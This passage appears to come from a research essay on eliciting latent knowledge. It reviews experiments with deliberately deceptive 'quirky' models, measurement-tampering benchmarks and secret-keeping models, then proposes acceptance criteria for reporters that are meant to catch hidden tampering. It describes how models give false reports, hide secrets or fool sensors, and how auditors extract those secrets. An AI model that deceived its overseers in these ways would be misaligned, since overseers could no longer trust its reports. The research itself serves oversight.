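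The group also tested networks on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few labelled examples, and looked at how the networks labelled other games. They computed two scores, each with a perfect value of 1. The first measures whether a network gives the same label to different games that lead to the same board, and the second whether it gives different labels to different boards. The transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other types of network improved on the first score after learning the game but got worse on the second, as one would expect if they had begun to treat different boards as the same.

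The models seem to have treated boards with the same legal moves as equivalent. When the researchers trained a network to output the full board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

This need not contradict the earlier work, in which altering the board inside Othello-GPT altered its moves. A network can represent the board and use it to predict moves, yet learn a new task from some other feature that fits a few examples better. For answering questions about the board, the probe results matter more. The newer results suggest that a network may also group situations in ways people wouldn't think to look for. Vafa and colleagues could test for this grouping only because they had thought of it, and they acknowledge that their method needs someone to specify a world model first.

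### Alice, Bob and the right answer

Othello-GPT can't show whether a method would find a direct translator or a human simulator, because nothing in its training rewards a report that differs from the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can show this. They trained each of eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 "quirky" models.

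A quirky model answers correctly if the question contains the name Alice but makes a systematic mistake if it contains the name Bob. For example, when the name is Bob, the model accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it marks 41 + 30 = 81 as true and 41 + 30 = 71 as false. When a question with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers based on whether the city is in the eastern hemisphere. The correct answers come from arithmetic, geographical records and existing sets of labelled questions.

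The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions. The model's output on these questions is correct, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either the output or the correct answer. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's hard questions, where the model's output is often wrong.

They scored a probe by how often it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best method scored 0.79. As a share of the performance gap recovered, the measure used in the weak-to-strong experiment, this is

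(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the method recovered 89%.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on late layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Choosing the layer that does best on Bob's questions would require labels that people lack in a real case, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions.

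Two methods that search for a "truth" direction mostly without labels recovered 54% each. When they learned from hard questions nobody had labelled, which is their appeal, they recovered only 15% and 36%. Probes also did worse when the wording of the questions varied, even though the model itself answered about as well as before. On one model, the average over all the methods fell from 63% to 41%, and one of the two mostly unlabelled methods fell from 67% to slightly below zero.

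The same paper also tested whether a detector could raise an alarm on Bob's questions. The detector was fitted to Alice's easy questions, without any examples of Bob, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. It did worse on subjects where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it wasn't only reacting to the name. This is a modest version of the anomaly detection that ARC hopes for. It needs no translation, but it doesn't give the right answer.

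A quirky model may be easier to read than a model whose false reports arose during ordinary training. The researchers added the mistakes with brief extra training that changed the model as little as possible. When they let the training change all the weights, the best method's result fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Longer and less artificial training might lower it further, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

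### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a test close to the SmartVault. Each case is a short program that puts a diamond in a vault and then has a protector and a robber each take several actions. Three sensors check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. Researchers can find out whether the diamond is really there by running the program and inspecting the vault.

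In one case, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and other lines of code have replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. All three sensors indicate a diamond. The researchers call such a case a fake positive.

A language model is first trained to predict the sensor readings. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the sensors are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. The task is to turn this predictor into a reporter that separates real diamonds from fake positives, without using a true label for any untrusted program.

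The most widely successful idea uses failed attempts at tampering. If a robber fools only two of the three sensors, the disagreement shows that something odd has happened. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, hoping it would also recognise tampering that fooled all three. It beat the simple methods on three of their four datasets. For the vault results, their paper states in one place that the better methods come close to a probe trained on the truth, but states in another that they don't.

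The other datasets have weaker sources of truth. One contains stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditors, and GPT-4 labels whether the money was really there. In another, GPT-4 labels whether a text meets a condition. A method that was right where GPT-4 was wrong would lose points. In the fourth dataset, the question is whether a program is correct, and the sensors are a few test cases. None of the new methods beat the simple ones there.

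That failure is hard to interpret because the language model was also bad at predicting the test results. It may not have represented whether the program was correct, in which case there was nothing to translate. To avoid this problem, the researchers had required that a model predict the sensors well and become accurate about the truth if trained on true labels.

The second requirement is useful for any test system. In the SmartVault problem statement, when a reporter got a case wrong, people had to judge whether the predictor had the information. In a test system, they can train a probe on the correct answers and see how well it does. With quirky models, a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so the methods that recovered less had missed information the model contained.

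The tricks in the Python vault come from 105 hand-written templates, 76 of which are reserved for untrusted programs. Nobody trained a robber to evade the detectors, so the results don't show how well the methods would work against a system that had learned to evade them.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to hide a particular fact. The first gives hints about a secret word but never states it, continuing the group's earlier work in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). The second follows a coded instruction and won't reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The researchers chose each secret, so they know exactly what it is. A smaller language model acts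 as the auditor and tries to guess the secret.

On direct questions, the most effective methods involved writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and letting it continue, without looking inside the model. In the coded-instruction and gender settings, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with methods of this kind. They worked much less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

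Tools that read the internal state also helped the auditor in most settings, but they helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its internal state at that moment may contain no trace of it. A good translation could fail in the same way if people apply it at the wrong time.

In an earlier draft, the same tools had appeared to work much better on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models almost entirely on conversations about the secret, so it affected the models' internal state whatever the topic. They fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. Any such model built with a small, narrow training set is likely to have the same flaw, which makes the model far too easy to read.

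Newer methods go beyond simple probes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's internal state to reveal what the model knows. The paper contrasts this with training a separate decoder to interpret that state. The persona and the decoder are both still reporters, and people have to train them on cases they can label, so either could turn out to be a human simulator.

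Old test systems also change as people reuse them. *MechELK* (2026) describes the quirky benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, though the original had twelve datasets, several of them arithmetic, so two results on "quirky models" may not be comparable.

### Concepts people already have

| | Small worlds | Models that answer falsely or keep secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Othello, orbits | Quirky models, the Python vault, secret-keeping models |
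| Source of truth | The rules of the game or the laws of motion | Arithmetic, records, running a program, a secret the builders chose, and sometimes GPT-4's opinion |
| Kind of mismatch | The network's concepts differ from the ones people try first | The output or the sensors differ from the truth, but the concepts are familiar |
| Main weakness | Nothing rewards a false report | The builders added the falsehood or the tricks by hand |

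A group could combine the two. Suppose a network predicts both the moves in Othello and a scoreboard that shows who is ahead, and a cheating player sometimes alters the scoreboard. To report who is really ahead, a reporter would have to find where the network represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", and ignore the scoreboard. None of the systems above requires a reporter to do both.

The main objection to all of these models is that their concepts are mostly ones people already have. "My disc" was hard to find but easy to understand. Nothing in Othello resembles the transistor attack, which people couldn't describe even if they found it, so a method could pass every test here and still fail on a messy model. The objection seems right, since people could put into words even the closest thing to an exception, the grouping of boards by their legal moves.

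But a method that can't find "mine" in a small network, or follows Bob's mistakes, is unlikely to do better on concepts nobody understands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that assistants propose 100 methods, 5 of which would work on the AI people care about. If a test on models whose knowledge can be checked passes 90% of the good methods and 20% of the bad ones, it leaves on average 4.5 good methods and 19 bad ones. The test removes 76 bad methods with little effort, but a method that passes still has only a 19% chance of being good.

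A good method can also fail because of an oddity in the test system, as may happen with networks compiled by Tracr. Before researchers permanently reject a promising method, they should find out why it failed or try it on a second system built differently.

### What a builder has to decide now

**Model size.** For the Python vault, Roger and colleagues used the smallest model that could predict the sensors well, which had 350 million parameters. That rule is sensible when assistants will try hundreds of methods, but size affects the results. On quirky models, methods recovered more of the gap when the model was more capable. ARC's counterexamples suggest that this trend could reverse once a predictor is far larger than the human model. A builder should prepare the same test at several sizes, let assistants do most of their work on the smallest, and check whether the better methods improve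 or get worse on the larger ones.

**Held-out subjects.** The best method for quirky models recovered 92% of the gap on questions about hemispheres but only 40% on science questions. A group that held out only one of these subjects would have been badly misled about how well the method works. The standard deviation across the nine subjects with usable scores is about 19 percentage points, so an average over four similar subjects would have a standard error of roughly 9 points.

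Comparing two methods on the same subjects is easier. The best method's lead over a simpler version averaged about 6 points and varied by about 7 points from subject to subject, so with four subjects the standard error of the lead would be 3 or 4 points. But five of the nine subjects are arithmetic, so a builder should hold out all the arithmetic subjects together, or all the geography subjects.

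The quirky models, the vault programs and the secret-keeping models are all public, and so are the papers that explain them. An assistant trained on recent text may already know that the secret words were "gold", "moon" and "flag". It may also know to look for "mine" in an Othello network, so finding it no longer shows that the assistant can discover an unexpected concept. Keeping a test private would avoid this problem, but other researchers couldn't then check the test for flaws.

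A builder can publish some examples and the code that produces the tests, and keep the scoring cases private. This is easy for secret words, since the same training works for any word. For Othello, the builder could change the rules, such as by making discs on some squares never flip, and train a new network. Changing only the rules may not be enough, because the assistant could still guess that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours". The builder should first check that the new network represents something an assistant wouldn't guess from the published papers.

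## Setting the criteria for accepting a translation

After a week with a test system such as the Python vault, an assistant will return a translation and a score. Somebody then has to decide whether people can rely on the translation in cases that nobody can check. They could require that the human's model and the AI's model behave alike under the translation, or that the translation's answers match people's labels. They could also require that changing the part of the network the translation refers to has the expected effect, or that the translation helps with new tasks. Each condition excludes some bad translations but lets others through in known ways.

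### Matching how two models behave

The oldest of these conditions comes from de Blanc's paper on ontological crises. He wanted a rule for carrying an agent's goal from an old model of the world to a new one. Both models have a finite number of states, which the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, the state changes probabilistically, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state.

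A translation φ turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into several with a probability for each. A second translation, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, although it need not be an exact inverse. De Blanc wanted a pair that would let either model stand in for the other. To predict what an action x does in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back:

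φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ,

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the tables of probabilities for action x in the old and new models. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and a state and its translation should lead to nearly the same observations. He measured each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. A program then searched for the pair with the smallest total.

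He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. From random starting points, the program settled on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

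| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent still heads for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The middle square is ambiguous because it is equally far from both ends, and neither the moves nor the observations favour one neighbour over the other. This doesn't matter for de Blanc's goal, but an agent that wanted to stand on the old square 2 would now give the new middle square half value. De Blanc remarks that translating a state there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but in his figures the middle square maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

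Symmetry would be a bigger problem in the SmartVault. If the AI's model contains a diamond and a glass copy that move alike and look alike on camera, swapping their names changes none of its predictions, so the diamond can't be identified by matching behaviour.

The condition can even favour the wrong translation. In an invented case, the human model of the vault has two states, "present" and "gone", and the camera shows an empty pedestal whenever the diamond is gone. The AI's model has a third state, in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows a fake image of it. The right translation of this state is "gone", but the human model then predicts that the camera will show an empty pedestal, while the AI's model predicts an image of the diamond. Translating the state as "present" removes the mismatch. Unless some action, such as opening the vault, exposes the difference, de Blanc's program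 would return a human simulator.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation on large models. It also can't show whether a translation is good enough, because some pair always has the smallest total even when no good translation exists. Checking behaviour over time is still an easy way to reject nonsense in ordinary cases, such as a translation under which the diamond leaves the country and comes back within a second.

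### Why matching the labels is too easy

A human simulator can match every label people can supply. Mathematical logic gives another reason not to rely on labels, one that would hold even if training produced only reporters that honestly look up the predictor's internal state in some dictionary.

In logic, an interpretation assigns each word of a language to something in a chosen domain. A sentence that is true under an interpretation has *model-theoretic truth*. This kind of truth is easy to achieve, because there are usually many interpretations that make every sentence in a set true. Training a reporter on labels amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes people's answers true. In the intended interpretation, "diamond" refers to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds, but in another it could refer to whatever the predictor uses to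 represent eggs, if that fit the labels.

Some of these false matches are accidents that more labels will remove. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 on-off signals that have nothing to do with the diamond, and people have labelled ten cases. Each signal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about one will match by chance. If the dictionary may also use rules such as "exactly one of these two signals is on", there are 499,500 possible pairs, and nearly 490 will match. With 30 labels, the expected number of matching pairs falls to about 0.0005.

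Adding more labels won't rule out a translation that has a general method of agreeing with people. If the predictor includes a model of human viewers, the dictionary can assign "the diamond is in the vault" to the predictor's own forecast of what a viewer would say. The reporter would then be reading the predictor's state accurately. Or the reporter could work out the viewer's answer first and then make up a dictionary under which that answer is true. This is possible in principle, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true.

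A group can rule out made-up dictionaries by requiring one dictionary for all cases, set before the test. It can catch the first method only by testing cases in which the viewer is wrong and the correct answer comes from somewhere else.

A translation can also get every label right and still leave out information people need. In 1763, nobody knew that the word "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an AI had known this, and had predicted that some treatment would turn a lump of jadeite in a vault into nephrite. If asked whether the jade would still be in the vault afterward, an honest reporter would have said yes, and every expert would have agreed. If people's welfare had depended on jadeite, that answer would have misled them badly.

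One remedy is for the reporter to answer the question under several more precise versions of the concept and flag it if the answers differ. Here the answer is "yes" if either mineral counts as jade and "no" if only jadeite does. But somebody has to propose the more precise versions, and nobody in 1763 would have thought to distinguish the two minerals without the AI's help. A very capable AI might also make so many distinctions that the reporter would flag nearly every question.

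### Changing the network and watching the effect

Researchers can use labels to check a reporter's answers. They can also use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network actually uses the variables described in a translation. They write a simple algorithm that uses these variables, make matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs change in the same way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both contain matching pictures or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

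- B₁ is 1 if the first two pictures match, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two pictures match, and 0 otherwise.

The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. For two identical diamonds and two smiling faces, both variables are 1, so the answer is "yes". If we run the algorithm on the same pictures but set B₂ to 0, the value it would have for a smile and a frown, the answer changes to "no". This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*.

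To find out whether a network has a variable like B₂, researchers make the same swap in the part they think represents it and check whether the output becomes "no". Gupta and colleagues made this kind of swap when they trained their networks. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the answers match after 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their answers match after every permitted swap.

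In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, B₁ corresponds to a pair of neurons. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers representing the first two pictures. Both neurons are at zero if the pictures match, and exactly one is above zero if they don't. A trained network usually spreads such information over many neurons, so researchers look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the network's internal state in new coordinates, some representing B₁ and others B₂. They swap the coordinates and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the coordinates was enough for a network trained on this task.

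### Maps that can fit anything

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, as long as researchers use only values that arise from real inputs, which is what they normally do. The proof needs five assumptions:

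- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always lead to different internal states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Because each input produces a distinct internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and select a state that produces the answer the algorithm would give, even if the network contains none of the algorithm's variables.

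The experiments show that this happens in practice. In a small, untrained network with random weights, a complicated map reached more than 80% accuracy for the picture-matching task. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's variable records which of the two is the giver. A complicated map reached perfect accuracy for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps, which include rotations, came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

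If people accept only linear maps, they may miss concepts that networks store in more complicated ways. In Othello-GPT, for example, a linear probe could find "mine" but not "black". Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be allowed to be, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

Geiger and colleagues reply that this problem is familiar from philosophy, where Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets researchers fully control the network's behaviour on the inputs in question. But they deny that every such map explains the behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child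 who really compares the two relations should manage the task with arrows that point up or down, even if she has only practised with faces.

This is the more useful standard for a translation, and one result from the original experiments supports it. The complicated map did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. So here too, the group has to hold back whole kinds of cases for testing.

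The group can also run the same search for a map on an untrained copy of the predictor, as a control that takes little extra work. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained predictor is no evidence that the predictor represents anything.

### A linear map can mislead too

Even simple maps can pass the swap test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from a language model that has learned that "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". They imagine adding one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and is connected to nothing else. The model's behavior doesn't change, but a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is singular or plural.

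Some invented numbers show how. Let g be the new neuron's value, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the value that controls the verb, which is singular if n is below zero and plural if it is above. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. The map uses two new coordinates,

u = g + n and v = g − n,

so that n = (u − v)/2. For "man", u is −1.5 and v is −0.5. For "woman", u is 0.5. A researcher who believes that u represents gender swaps in the value from "woman" and leaves v alone. Converting back gives n = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the model now predicts "are". The swap worked only because the map had joined an unused signal to one that controls the output.

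Real models have no such extra neuron, but they have many directions that separate inputs and many that change outputs. In a language model with about a billion parameters, Sutter and colleagues found a map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that made gender appear to control the verb.

Their second example is more plausible, because researchers had seriously proposed the variable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A search using the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the swap test. The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map used, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right,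 compared with 99.1% before, which suggests it hardly needed them. The researchers caution that this isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They conclude that a faithful translation must pass the swap test but that passing isn't enough. A removal test is therefore a sensible addition.

Swaps have a further weakness in the vault example. Once the camera shows a fake image, moving the diamond does not change the footage. An algorithm that describes the vault correctly therefore predicts no change after a swap, and swapping something irrelevant produces no change either, so every candidate passes in the cases people worry about. To learn anything in these cases, researchers need an output that does depend on the diamond, such as what the owner will find on opening the vault, but a predictor that forecasts only camera footage may not have such an output.

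### Usefulness on unseen tasks

Pfau's *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes to judge interpretability methods by whether they help with tasks that their inventor hasn't seen. One AI agent develops a method for examining a model. The method analyses the model once, without any information about the tasks. A second agent then uses the analysis to answer questions about how the model behaves. The reward is

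R = E_t [ R_t ( E_x [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ],

where v is the analysis, I is the method that uses it, t is a task, x is an example from the task, and R_t is the scoring rule for that task. E stands for an average, first over the examples in a task and then over the tasks.

In a suitable task, finding the answer by running the model many times takes a lot of computation, but people can check an answer automatically. Pfau's examples include estimating how well a model could do with the best possible prompt and predicting which of several training examples would improve it most. Once somebody has found the answers by brute force, they can be used to score any number of methods. Pfau expects about 25 tasks to be enough, including those the first agent can practise on. He rules out tasks in which another AI judges the answer, because the agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

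The second agent could solve many of the tasks without any help, so its score alone doesn't show that the method contributed. Pfau therefore has it do each task with and without the method, and rewards both better answers and less computation. Suppose the agent gets 70% of answers right with 100 units of computation alone, and 72% with 40 units when it uses the method. The method is credited with the two extra points and the 60 units saved. The initial analysis doesn't count towards these totals. If it took 1,000 units, the savings would make up for it only after 17 such tasks, so a group that cares about total computation should record it separately. Pfau also warns that the right weighting of accuracy against computation may be hard to find.

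A commenter asked whether the second agent stays the same, since Pfau's pseudo-code and formula seem to differ on this. The group would need to settle that first, because if the second agent can also improve, a rising score may mean only that this agent has become better at the tasks.

The condition rules out a translation that merely fits a fixed set of labels, but a method can be useful without being a translation. Pfau considers what would happen if agents became far better than people at raising the reward, and gives these probabilities for where progress would level off for a year:

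| Outcome | Pfau's probability |
|---|---|
| A full account of the network, with its concepts matched to human ones | 5% |
| An account in terms of newly discovered parts that explains most of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of tools for particular tasks, with little general insight | 25% |
| Methods that look only at behaviour win on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Only the first is a solution to ontology identification. In the third and fourth, which together get 40%, the score rises but people understand little more than before. The benefits may also not extend beyond the tasks. Pfau doubts that a method developed on short inputs would reveal a goal that a model pursues over much longer periods.

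Usefulness is therefore a good way to choose between translations that have passed other tests, but it isn't a good reason to accept one. The tasks are worth preparing now, because assistants could start on them immediately and finding the answers takes a lot of computation.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, showing that a concept is a natural latent establishes that a translation exists. This doesn't give us another criterion for accepting an assistant's candidate, because the candidate could still be the wrong translation.

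### How many cases are enough

Suppose a group tests one translation on 300 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the group can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

This is less reassuring when assistants produce many candidates. A translation that is wrong 1% of the time passes the test with probability

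0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

Of 1,000 such translations, about 49 would pass. The group would have a folder of perfect scores, and each of them would seem to justify the same 95% confidence. To keep the expected number of false passes below 0.05, it needs enough cases, n, that

1,000 × 0.99ⁿ < 0.05,

which gives n = 986, or roughly 990 cases. The number grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates with a 1% error rate | Cases needed, with no errors allowed |
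|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 100 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 986 |

Every tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 229 cases, but the group has to decide at the start how many candidates it will allow and count the failures as well as the successes.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects good translations. A translation that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would get through 986 cases without an error only 37% of the time. It's better to use more cases and allow a few errors. With 2,000 cases and up to four errors allowed, that same translation would pass about 95% of the time, and the expected number of false passes among 1,000 bad translations is about 0.016.

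All these figures assume that the cases are independent and come from the same range of situations in which people will use the translation. Hidden tampering breaks this assumption. A human simulator makes no errors on footage from nights when nobody tampered with the camera, whether there are 300 cases or 3 million. The figures also no longer hold if assistants can see their results and adjust the translation to the test cases.

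Adding tampering to the test helps, but a thousand versions of one trick are not independent cases, so the relevant count is the number of kinds of trick the translation can handle. If it handles all of 20 kinds, the same calculation shows with 95% confidence only that it would fail on less than 14% of kinds. Even this requires the 20 to be a random sample of all the kinds of trick the AI might use, and nobody knows how to draw one.

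A low average error rate can also mislead, because the AI searches for plans that get a good report. Suppose it considers 100,000 plans, ten of which keep the diamond safe, and the reporter wrongly answers "safe" for one in 1,000 of the others. About 110 plans get a "safe" answer, and the diamond is lost in about 100 of them. The test cases should therefore include both typical plans and plans that a search selected because they look good.

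### A sample protocol

The following protocol is for a simulated vault, where the simulation records the diamond's true location. The numbers are illustrative. The group settles the whole protocol before assistants begin.

| Step | Rule | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write the bar | The group fixes the question, the pass marks, the permitted kinds of map, and a limit of 1,000 candidates | People |
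| Seal the cases | Someone who builds no translations keeps 2,000 ordinary cases and 2,000 hidden thefts, with 100 thefts of each of 20 kinds that assistants haven't seen | People choose the tricks and check that the right answers are clear |
| Test the bar | Before any real candidate, a separate team tries to get a human simulator through | People and assistants build it, and a program scores it |
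| Check the answers | At most four errors in each group of 2,000, and "can't tell" in at most 5% of each | A program |
| Swap | At least 95% agreement on kinds of object that nobody used to find the map, and no more than 60% for the same search on an untrained predictor | A program |
| Remove | Without the part that the translation refers to, the predictor gets clearly worse at forecasts that depend on the diamond's location | A program measures the drop, and people decide whether it is enough |
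| Review | People who didn't work on the translation look for a situation that the tests left out | People |

Assistants can practise without limit on other cases with known answers. Each candidate translation gets one test on the sealed cases, and the assistant learns only whether it passed. Over 1,000 attempts, even these results reveal something about the sealed cases, so the group should replace them after each round.

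Three people who have no stake in any candidate translation control the acceptance criteria. They can tighten the criteria at any time but can loosen them only between rounds, with written reasons and new sealed cases, so that nobody can relax a rule to save a promising translation. Assistants may propose changes to the criteria, and may well find mistakes that people missed, but they cannot vote on them.

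The recorded answers to some sealed cases may be wrong. A candidate's builder never sees these cases, so they can't ask for one to be dropped when the candidate's answer differs from the recorded one. The person who keeps the cases sends a sample of these disagreements to reviewers, without revealing which answer came from the candidate. If the reviewers correct a recorded answer, the group scores every candidate again.

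A candidate fails if it misses any pass mark, if its dictionary changes from case to case, or if its builder has had access to the sealed cases. If the human simulator passes, the criteria are faulty, and the group accepts no candidate until it has found out why. Retraining the predictor cancels an earlier acceptance, because the new version may store the diamond's location differently.

A program can do the counting in the fourth and fifth steps, and today's assistants could probably run both steps within days. People have to decide which answers are clear, how large a drop is enough, whether the simulation is similar enough to the real vault for the result to apply to it, and which 20 tricks to include. If none of the tricks resembles the transistor attack, a reporter that misses that attack can get full marks in every step, unless a reviewer happens to think of the attack.
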